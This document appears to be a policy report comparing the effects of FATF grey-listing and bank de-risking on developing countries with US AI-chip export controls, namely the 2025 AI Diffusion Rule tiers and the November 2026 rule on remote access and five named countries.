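The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. It is based on quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 for 81 mostly emerging or developing countries, 28 of which FATF had listed. A country with weak institutions might lose investment whether or not FATF listed it, so Kida and Paetzold had to control for many other influences, from American interest rates to the country's own credit rating. Controlling for all of them would have made the estimate very imprecise, and choosing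 among them by hand could have biased it.

Kida and Paetzold used a statistical technique called lasso to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates. Lasso adds a penalty for the weight a model gives to each variable, so variables that explain little drop out. They ran it once to find variables that predict capital inflows and again to find those that predict listing. They then estimated the effect of listing while holding both sets constant.

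On average, inflows fell by 7.6 per cent of GDP in a window from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent. GDP here is quarterly, so the average quarterly loss was about 1.9 per cent of annual GDP. With a window of one quarter on either side, the estimate was 4.8 per cent.

Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller effect. Their data cover 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had listed, and most observations fall between 2005 and 2022. They used lasso and a more flexible machine-learning method, and tested for a sudden drop in the quarter when FATF published its decision. Bank and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, and they put the total cost at about 1.1 per cent of annual GDP. Bank inflows fell more than twice as much in emerging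 and developing countries as in advanced ones. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss, perhaps because banks that have closed a correspondent account are slow to open a new one.

Some researchers doubt that listing has much effect. U4's *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)* reports that Mariani and Nel (2022) found no evidence that capital flows shrank in Uganda, Ethiopia or Tunisia after listing. It also reports Delport's objection that investors may be reacting to what they already knew about the weak controls that led to the listing. The test at the publication date partly addresses this objection, because a country's controls do not suddenly worsen in the quarter when FATF meets. The lower estimate is safer because of that test and the larger number of listed countries. A loss of around 1 per cent of GDP is still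 large for a measure with no formal penalty.

### Remittances to Somalia

Banks can also cut off a country that FATF has not listed. Somalia is not in Kida and Paetzold's record of every listing between 2000 and 2017, but it nearly lost its main financial link with the outside world during those years.

In the mid-2010s Somalis abroad sent home about $1.3 billion a year, which families spent on food, school fees and medicine. Somalia had hardly any working banks, so senders relied on money-transfer firms. A sender in London or Minneapolis paid cash to an agent, and the firm's office in Somalia paid the relative. To move the money out of Britain or the United States, the firm needed an ordinary bank account there.

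In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest firm serving Somalia, which won a temporary court order that November and settled with the bank the next year. In 2014 an American regulator ordered Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, to tighten its controls. The bank closed the accounts of its Somali money-transfer clients in February 2015.

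The banks had reason to worry. In 2013 a jury in San Diego convicted four Somali immigrants, one of whom worked for a money-transfer firm, of sending several thousand dollars to al-Shabaab. But the account closures did not stop the transfers. Some firms found other banks, and others sent cash by courier, often through Dubai, which made the money harder for the police to trace. Dahabshiil could sue Barclays in London because it was a customer, but the families in Somalia who depended on the money had no such claim, and they had no vote in the country whose regulators the bank feared.

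FATF now says that controls must not disrupt remittances or humanitarian aid, and FIN-FSA, the Finnish regulator, repeats this position in *International cooperation* (2026). In June 2026 FATF also amended its rule on terrorist sanctions so that it does not block humanitarian assistance (FATF 2026). Neither step changes a bank's incentives if the bank expects its regulator to punish a mistake far more severely than an unnecessary refusal.

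### Rules on charities

After the September 2001 attacks, FATF adopted a special rule on charities, now Recommendation 8, describing them as "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. This gave governments an internationally respectable reason to control organisations they already disliked.

Uganda set up its Financial Intelligence Authority in 2014 while it was trying to leave the grey list. In December 2020, ten months after FATF listed the country again and a few weeks before a presidential election, the authority had banks freeze the accounts of the Uganda National NGO Forum and the Uganda Women's Network on suspicion of financing terrorism. It released the accounts after the election. Also in December 2020, Türkiye, a FATF member, passed a law that let the interior ministry suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges, and presented it as a response to FATF's criticism.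 FATF still put Türkiye on the grey list the following year.

The Art of Service's *FATF 40 Recommendations*, a commercial guide, dates FATF's revisions of the charity rule to 2016 and 2023. In the first, FATF removed the claim that charities are particularly vulnerable and told states to concentrate on those at real risk. In the second, it made more explicit that controls must be proportionate and not unduly disrupt legitimate work. These changes give a Ugandan charity a better argument against its government, but no way to make FATF intervene. FATF still asks for some oversight in its action plans. In June 2025, one listed country had not yet shown that it had begun "risk-based monitoring" of non-profits.

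### The case for the regime

Financial crime does great harm in poor countries. FATF (2024) argues that corruption, tax evasion and organised crime take billions of dollars a year away from services such as health and education. Its president, Giles Thomson, put the worldwide cost of fraud at about $500 billion a year, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Some of that fraud comes from compounds where criminals force trafficked workers to deceive victims online. Thomson also said that evaluators had found low effectiveness in 84 per cent of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries.

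Listing produces reforms. Mauritius created a compulsory register of company owners before it left the list in 2021. Côte d'Ivoire, which FATF listed in October 2024, strengthened bank supervision and brought more prosecutions (allAfrica, *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms*, 2026). Of the 112 countries and jurisdictions FATF had publicly named by October 2024, 85 had made the required reforms and left the process, according to figures reproduced in *"Black and grey" lists* by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

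Those figures count completed plans and are not evidence that crime fell. Uganda left the list in 2017 and returned in 2020. U4 cites a UN office's finding that some African governments rushed through laws under pressure and then failed to apply them, for lack of money, skill or political will. The regional bodies help by training investigators and drafting legislation, though many are also short of resources.

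Between June 2025 and October 2026, FATF removed ten African countries from the list and added none. Mali and Tanzania came off in June 2025; Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa in October 2025; Algeria and Namibia in June 2026; and Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2026.

FATF has also changed its criteria. More than a third of the least developed countries had appeared on the grey list, according to IFC Review's *A united front*. In 2024 FATF decided to review such countries only if its members agree that they pose a significant risk, and to give those it reviews up to two years to improve. It expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the next round. Non-members have also gained some voice. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand took part in the October 2026 meeting under their own flags, though as guests of the president,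 according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

### Banks compared with chip sellers and AI developers

Governments increasingly expect AI suppliers to vet their customers as banks do. Chip exporters must ask who the buyer is and where the chips will go. An American rule of November 2026 gives data centres a role in customer checks, and some AI developers ask users for proof of identity. A compliance officer at a cloud company therefore has much the same incentives as one at Barclays. Accepting the wrong customer can bring a heavy penalty at home, while refusing a small one loses the company little.

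If AI suppliers behave like banks, they will mainly turn away universities, charities and young companies in poor countries, whose business is worth less than the cost of checking them properly. Large buyers should do better than the banking precedent suggests, because a supplier with a billion-dollar chip order to fill will pay lawyers to obtain the licence.

FATF's list differs from AI rules in important ways, several of which favour FATF. Its members undergo the same evaluations as everyone else, and in October 2026 they adopted reports on Mexico and the United States. American export controls are not reciprocal in this way. FATF also publishes its criteria and each listed country's remaining tasks, so ministers in Côte d'Ivoire knew what they had to do. A government that cannot buy chips because Washington fears they will reach China may have no such list to work through. Police and courts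 also have decades of evidence about how criminals launder money. The gravest harms that AI rules are meant to prevent have not yet happened, so it is harder to judge whether a country's safeguards against them are good enough.

The effects of refusal also differ by product. Somali firms that lost their bank accounts could still carry cash, but a laboratory that cannot buy the newest chips has no easy substitute. Chips that have already arrived, however, usually keep working if relations with the supplier break down. Providers can cut off cloud services and commercial AI models overnight, much as a bank can close an account.

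## The 2025 plan to sort countries into three tiers

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The bureau's earlier chip rules had concentrated on China and on countries that might pass chips to China. The new rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, but eased the requirement much more for some countries than for others.

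The bureau justified the plan by warning that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could help foreign armies and police states. It also argued that American security depends on keeping the lead in AI. In the same document, it said AI could bring better medicines, climate forecasts and schooling to poorer countries.

### Who was in each tier

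The top tier contained 18 close partners of the United States, none of them a developing country: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 European countries. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.

The bottom tier consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo. The bureau already presumed it would refuse licences for these places, and the rule kept that policy. The group includes China and Russia, but also some very poor states. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea and Haiti among its members. A country can be on an arms-embargo list because of a civil war, without any record of reselling chips. A university in Kinshasa would probably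 have been refused a licence however well it guarded its machines.

Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Brazil, Kenya and Bangladesh, as well as Poland and Switzerland. Buyers there could place small orders without a licence, apply for a licence within a national cap, or seek approval as a trusted data-centre company.

### How many chips each limit allowed

The bureau set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16). The rule covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and some chips with a lower TPP but high computing power for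 their area.

The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual ratings, so dividing a limit by 15,800, the rating of one H100, gives the number of H100s it allowed.

| Limit for middle-tier countries | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
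| National cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| One company with "national" approval in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

These results match the figures American officials gave publicly. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the national cap at 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 with an agreement. TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* quotes the White House figure of roughly 1,700 chips for small orders.

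The national cap was a three-year total. The bureau would normally approve a licence below the cap and would refuse one above it. Small orders did not count towards the cap because they did not need a licence. But this exemption did not cover chips bought through a distributor, which could have been a problem for a university in a country where Nvidia's suppliers do not sell directly.

At 40 per cent of its top speed, a reasonable rate for training, an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. A developer with 50,000 of them could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the rule's threshold for a highly advanced model, in about two months, while one with 1,700 would need nearly five years. The small-order exemption therefore allowed far too few chips to compete with the leading developers, though enough for most academic research.

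Each middle-tier country had the same cap on chips, whatever its size. The cap allowed one chip for every 60 people in Namibia and one for every 29,000 in India.

### Approved data centres

Companies could exceed the national cap if the bureau approved them as "validated end users". Of the two versions of this status, the "universal" one was open to companies based in the United States or a top-tier country, and let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. They could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the top-tier countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

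Companies based anywhere outside the bottom tier could apply for "national" approval, one country at a time. The bureau set the limits for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. So a company in Kenya could have built a very large data centre, but not one large enough for the most advanced models.

In return, the Kenyan company would have had to give the bureau a list of its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it. Twice a year it would have reported its stock of chips and its current customers, and American officials could have asked to review its records on site. It would also have had to:

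- show that it could verify that the chips had not left Kenya;
- remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by Chinese companies from its supply chain;
- follow American restrictions on investing in China as if it were an American company.

This part of the rule would have given the United States the most say over what happened inside a developing country. The company would have agreed to the terms, but its customers might never have known about them. The bureau could ask the Kenyan government for assurances before granting approval, but it did not have to.

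### The control on model weights

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers have not published the weights, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bureau would normally refuse licences for companies based outside the United States and the top tier. It argued that a thief who copies the weights once can keep the model for good and pass it on to anyone.

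The control exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open one. The rule placed no new restriction on using a closed model over the internet, so a software firm in Dhaka could have kept paying for access to an American model, though it could not have obtained a copy to run on its own servers.

Models trained abroad could also come under American control. If a Brazilian laboratory had trained a closed model above the threshold on chips covered by American law, it would have needed American permission to send the weights out of Brazil or transfer them to another company within the country, unless the model was less capable than the best open one.

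### How American law reaches chips made in Taiwan

Most advanced AI chips never pass through the United States. American officials claim authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to some goods made abroad with American technology.

The rule has two tests. A controlled chip meets the first if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose main equipment is such a product. Chip designers and manufacturers depend so heavily on American software and tools that nearly every advanced chip meets this test. The second test concerns the chip's destination. Earlier versions covered particular groups of countries, but the AI Diffusion Rule replaced those groups with the word "worldwide". A Taiwanese manufacturer would therefore have needed an American licence or exemption to send an advanced chip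 to Nairobi, even if no American company took part in the sale.

In *Rationed Intelligence* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, writes that foreign companies obey the rules because the United States can put violators on its Entity List, which cuts them off from American business. Hardly any large technology company can do without American software, customers and banks. Penalties also include prison, fines and the loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

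The same reasoning can apply to Chinese products. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using any of three Huawei Ascend chips "risks violating U.S. export controls", according to the law firm O'Melveny. A middle-tier country that ran short of American chips and turned to China might therefore still have faced American export controls.

### A larger quota for governments that signed

A middle-tier government could double its national cap by giving the United States security assurances. According to the White House, this meant bringing its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security into line with American efforts. The government would have had to hold its own companies' exports to American standards, though export rules are ordinarily a matter for its own parliament. The list of countries that had given such assurances was empty when the bureau published the rule.

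Whether signing would have been consent depends on the baseline. Compared with the cap of 50,000, signing would have offered a government a gain that it was free to turn down. But the United States had set that cap alone. Without the rule, American law required licences for advanced chips bound for about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), and Brazil was not among them. By signing, Brazil would have made promises to regain part of the access its companies had before the rule. This is closer to the conditions donors put on aid than to a free bargain, although Brazil had more power to refuse than a country dependent on aid.

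Some countries would have been better off under the rule. About 40 already needed licences to buy chips. Each buyer in those outside Country Group D:5 could have bought up to about 1,700 chips a year without a licence.

The terms of the offer were also vague, because the rule left the assurances to negotiation, where governments can add conditions unrelated to safety. In early 2026 the Commerce Department drafted, then withdrew, another chip rule that would have required security assurances from governments hosting the largest clusters. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports that the draft would also have made the clusters' operators invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. That investment would not stop chips from reaching China.

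### Kumar's legal argument

Kumar objects that one state sorted all the others, and that a middle-tier country had no international forum in which to contest its place, no right to an explanation and no appeal. Kumar does not argue that the controls were bad policy.

International law gives such a country few grounds to challenge the restrictions, because states have a broad right to control what leaves their territory. The main limits come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade restricts export quotas on goods. However, Article XXI of the agreement allows a state to take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations.

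The United States has long held that each state alone may judge whether it meets this exception. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia over goods in transit. The panel said it could review whether an emergency existed but left the state wide discretion over how to respond. No panel has yet ruled on AI chip controls.

"No forum" is a little too strong, because Brazil or Kenya could have complained to the WTO that the national cap was an illegal export quota. But the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A state that loses before a panel can still file an appeal, which stops the ruling from taking effect, so Kumar's conclusion holds in practice.

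These countries could not have relied on the Wassenaar Arrangement either, in which about 40 states agree on lists of sensitive goods to control. It works by consensus, and according to Kumar, Russia has effectively blocked new controls on advanced chips since invading Ukraine in 2022. The United States imposed its own controls and sought cooperation from close allies such as Japan and the Netherlands.

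Kumar also appeals to the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter and to the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. This is the weaker part of the case because neither obliges the United States to sell chips. Sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing but does not entitle them to the same goods, and the declaration is not a binding treaty.

American procedure gave little opportunity to contest the rule. The bureau issued it without first publishing a draft for comment, and accepted comments until 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of it. American companies could lobby Congress, but they could not easily bring a legal challenge. The export-control statute, as published by GovInfo, exempts the powers used to make the rule, with narrow exceptions, from the ordinary law on rule-making and judicial review.

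As a remedy, Kumar proposes making the criteria public, giving affected states a say in setting them, and adding some kind of review. Kumar concedes that this would still sort countries, and that technologically strong states would still have the most influence over the criteria. As a precedent, Kumar cites the 1996 change from CoCom, a Cold War export-control bloc that excluded the states it targeted, to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which admitted more countries and published its lists.

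### Arguments for the tiers

Defenders of the rule could start from Kumar's concession that states may control their own exports. That principle applies more clearly to a chip shipped from California than to one made in Taiwan, where American authority rests on the technology used to make it.

They could also argue that the caps would not have affected most poor countries. At about $25,000 each, a rough price for an H100, 50,000 chips would cost $1.25 billion and draw about 35 megawatts, excluding cooling. Few low-income countries had plans on that scale, and a university with less than $40 million to spend could have used the small-order exemption. The argument is plausible, but no official figures exist to test it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* was meant to give a running count of the chips licensed to each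 country, but it was last updated on the day the rule appeared. The argument is also much weaker for India, Brazil and Indonesia, which have large populations and growing data-centre industries.

The most important defence of the rule is that it aimed to stop chips from reaching China. The bureau cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not get at home. A worldwide licence requirement makes sense if buyers can move to a new country whenever the United States restricts sales to the one they were using.

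This explains the worldwide licence better than it explains the tiers. The bureau published no finding about chip smuggling in Namibia or Bangladesh. It put a country in the middle tier because the country was on neither of the other lists, which resembles the British argument after 2001 that officials need not show a link between a particular weak state and a threat. The rule was also partly about keeping the most advanced AI in the United States and allied countries. To enter the top tier, a country needed good safeguards against smuggling, and its companies also had to be likely to use AI in ways that served the security and foreign-policy interests of the United States and its allies. Even a company with excellent safeguards would have stayed about a year behind the frontier under national approval. American companies had to keep half their computing power at home even if they wanted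 to build in Japan or Britain, which the bureau considered low-risk.

### How the rule ended

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports strong opposition from countries in the lower tiers and from the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, which warned that buyers would turn to China. The European Commission objected that the rule gave some EU members "second-tier status".

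Middle-tier countries therefore had some influence in practice, through diplomacy and through the American companies that wanted to sell to them. The companies' support depends on the size of the market, so Nvidia has a strong reason to lobby for sales to India and very little reason to lobby for sales to Malawi.

The Commerce Department did not formally rescind the rule for another year and a half. In May 2026 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule that the department should have sent to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The department formally rescinded the tiers in November 2026, in the same document that set new controls on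 data centres and on exports to five named countries. The document states that the old rule "has never been enforced", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence of the powers that American officials were prepared to claim over other countries' access to AI, but not of how those powers would have affected those countries.

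## The November 2026 rule on data centres and five named countries

The US government replaced the three tiers with narrower controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026 and brought it into force three days later. Under its two main provisions, suppliers need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. They also need one to send these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whoever will use them, unless the recipient is American.

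Most developing countries are better off than they would have been under the tiers. A company in Kenya, India or Bangladesh faces no national cap and needs no American licence to buy chips for ordinary customers. The burden falls on the five named countries, all developing except Singapore, and on the embargoed states, many of which are very poor.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Since 2022 American rules have barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. But an engineer in Shanghai can still use these chips by renting machines over the internet in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to a commentary in the National Law Review (2026), demand for chips fell in China and rose in nearby countries, until observers regularly counted Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of advanced American chips. People in the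 industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) presented the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing controls. The reasoning is sound if those controls are worth having, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips.

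Officials also worry about smuggling. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. The affair had hardened opinion in Washington and led Nvidia's chief executive to resign days before the rule appeared.

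This explains the choice of the four Asian countries much better than the choice of Brazil, which is far from the trade that worried officials.

### The limit on rented computing power

The licence requirement for data centres applies above 12 million TPP, the measure of computing power that the tier plan also used. The National Law Review commentary equates this to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 334 of the newer B200s. At about $25,000 each, the H100s would cost about $19 million. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, calls the threshold notably low, since the tier plan would have let a single buyer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

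A cluster of this size is much too small to train a leading model. At the speed assumed earlier for the tiers, 758 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the old plan's threshold for a highly advanced model. But a low limit makes it harder for a developer to rent many small clusters and combine them. The rule also guards against this by adding together data centres that share work over a network.

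The limit also covers indirect customers. If a Brazilian AI company rented more than 12 million TPP from a data centre in Chile and supplied its models to a client in Shanghai, BIS would count that computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company, so the data centre's supplier would need a licence.

The one exception is for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those that online shops use. The supplier must report the Chinese or other restricted customer to BIS. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it, because the rule's preamble suggests that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

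### Control over chips already abroad

The rule also applies to chips shipped long ago. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the new use as a "transfer" within Thailand, although no chip has moved. The operator then needs an American licence. WilmerHale notes that this licence requirement applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies running data centres abroad are not exempt.

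This is the rule's greatest interference in another country's affairs. The Thai company owns the machines, they are in Thailand, and its contract with the Chinese customer may be legal there. But an American office can now forbid the contract, so Thailand has lost some of what Krasner calls Vattelian sovereignty, its freedom from outside authority within its own borders.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can also put people who evade the rule on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. An operator that ignores the deadline can probably keep running its existing chips but may never get another shipment, which is a serious threat because its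 equipment becomes outdated quickly.

Since 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips "for an entity" based in China or another embargoed country. Many companies understood this to cover sales but not rentals. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now holds that the phrase always covered a data centre that gave more than half of its computing power to such a company, and tells violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's assertions about earlier deals as "significant but contestable".

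Before the rule came out, The Straits Times reported that Nvidia made its cloud partners limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent. This lends BIS some support, because at least one large supplier seems to have thought a majority share was risky. But a Malaysian operator without Nvidia's legal resources could easily have read the old rule as allowing a majority share.

### Checks on a customer's customers

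A chip supplier must now obtain, and be able to show BIS, evidence of the checks that a foreign data centre makes on its customers. The checks must cover whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

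American suppliers can therefore demand information that the host government may not have. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that his ministry had no details of the data centres' Chinese customers when the rule took effect. Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian research firm MBSB, explained in the same article that operators had never had to disclose these customers and that most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

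Suppliers and data centres therefore have the same reason to turn away small customers with complicated ownership as banks had when they closed the accounts of Somali money-transfer companies.

### The licence for five countries

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, determined that the five named countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will pass chips on to forbidden users. According to a second article in the National Law Review (2026), BIS will judge each licence application on its effect on American national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement. BIS can add more countries to the five.

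The new rule is harsher on small buyers in the five countries than the plan it replaced. It drops the exemption for small orders, and most other exceptions do not apply to these countries, so a university in São Paulo will normally need a licence for even a handful of advanced chips.

The permission requirement does not apply if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, the supplier only has to file monthly reports naming the parties, the destination, the product and the quantity. A Japanese or German company in Johor is not exempt, so it also needs permission, unlike an American competitor there.

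BIS has a practical argument for the exemption, which is that it can inspect and punish an American parent more easily than a Malaysian one, and the monthly reports would reveal unusual purchases. Exempt companies must also still obey the limit on renting to Chinese customers. But an American headquarters does not guarantee good conduct. BIS's *News and Updates* records that in February 2026 the American firm Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million in penalties for shipping chip-making equipment to a blacklisted company in China through its Korean subsidiary. In June the German firm Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over sales to Huawei, which shows that BIS can also penalise foreign companies. An exemption for any company with a good record and regular audits would have dealt with the risk more directly.

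The effect on local industry could be large even if BIS approves most applications. A lender choosing between two data centres in Johor will see that one can order chips at once and the other has to wait for BIS approval. Over time this would favour American cloud companies, leaving Malaysian and Brazilian firms to rent from them. BIS did not give this as a purpose of the rule, though its announcement expressed a commitment to promoting American technology around the world.

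The table shows how a buyer's position depends on where the buyer has its headquarters.

| Buyer | To buy advanced chips | To rent more than 12 million TPP outside the US |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan company in Kenya | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Licence, decided case by case | No licence |
| American company in Malaysia | No licence, but the supplier reports monthly | No licence |
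| Congolese company in any country | Licence, normally refused | Data centre needs a licence, decided case by case |
| Chinese company in China | Licence, normally refused, but case by case for some chips | Data centre needs a licence, decided case by case |

The table assumes that the first three buyers have no parent company in an embargoed country and do no AI work for companies based there.

### Pressure on governments

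Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS also told governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond by restricting imports from them, requiring new licences or downgrading their status under American export controls.

Import limits would affect trade well beyond chips. If a government failed to police its data centres, its exporters of furniture or rubber gloves could lose American customers. On the scale of outside intervention, this is a threat to withdraw market access in order to change policy on data centres. BIS has threatened such measures but has not used them, and sudden import limits would also hurt American buyers.

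The treatment of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a rich Gulf state, suggests what earns a country better terms. In July 2026 BIS raised the UAE's status and approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. BIS cited the country's commitment to preventing diversion, which is the kind of reason that fits a safety rule. It also cited the UAE's standing as a major defence partner, its support for American security interests, and its reaffirmed promise to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. Malaysia could match the UAE's controls on smuggling and still have much less to offer as a military partner or investor.

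When the rule took effect, Malaysia had no agreed list of tasks to complete, unlike a country on the money-laundering grey list. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported on 18 November that the Malaysian government was still asking what the US required.

### Poor countries on the arms-embargo list

The data-centre limit applies to companies from Macau and from Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo. Katten lists the members at the date of the rule. Among those that are poor, at war or both are:

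- in Africa, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Libya, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Zimbabwe;
- in Asia and the Middle East, Afghanistan, Iraq, Lebanon, Myanmar and Syria;
- in the Americas, Haiti, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

Katten also includes Cambodia and Yemen, for a total of 24 members. The other law firm's commentary in the National Law Review gives a total of only 22, so the status of one or two countries is uncertain.

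A company based in Kinshasa will normally be refused a licence to buy advanced chips, even if it plans to install them abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes May 2026 guidance in which BIS confirmed that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, regardless of where the company takes delivery. A Congolese firm with a branch in Nairobi therefore needs a licence that Kenyan firms there do not.

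A Congolese start-up that needs a few dozen chips can still rent them in South Africa and stay far below 12 million TPP. But the law firms describe this threshold differently. WilmerHale says it covers the total access that restricted companies receive at a data centre or a linked group of them, while Katten says it covers what the data centre provides to a single restricted company. If the limit is a total, the start-up shares it with every Chinese customer on the same network, and an operator close to the limit would have good reason to drop the start-up and keep a larger client.

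An arms embargo on a country is weak evidence of whether a hospital or bank there would misuse an AI chip, and American officials have treated arms embargoes and chip controls separately before. In October 2023 Cyprus, a member of the European Union, was also in Country Group D:5, but Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) does not list it among the destinations that needed a chip licence.

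China now has an advantage over the poorest members of the group. In January 2026 BIS began to review sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. The buyer must screen its customers, an independent American laboratory must test the product, and the sale must not reduce supplies to American customers. According to Katten, only chips destined for China or Macau qualify for this treatment. A company in South Sudan faces a presumption of refusal for the same chips.

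BIS could reply that a weak state cannot stop soldiers or smugglers from seizing the machines, and that a special procedure for South Sudan would cost more than the trade is worth. Few companies in these countries could afford or power a large cluster anyway. These points have some force, and they suggest that the present harm is small. But they do not justify giving a buyer that can show good safeguards less consideration than one in China, the main target of the controls.

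### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's response is the best documented of the five, and the country had a lot to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the industry since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

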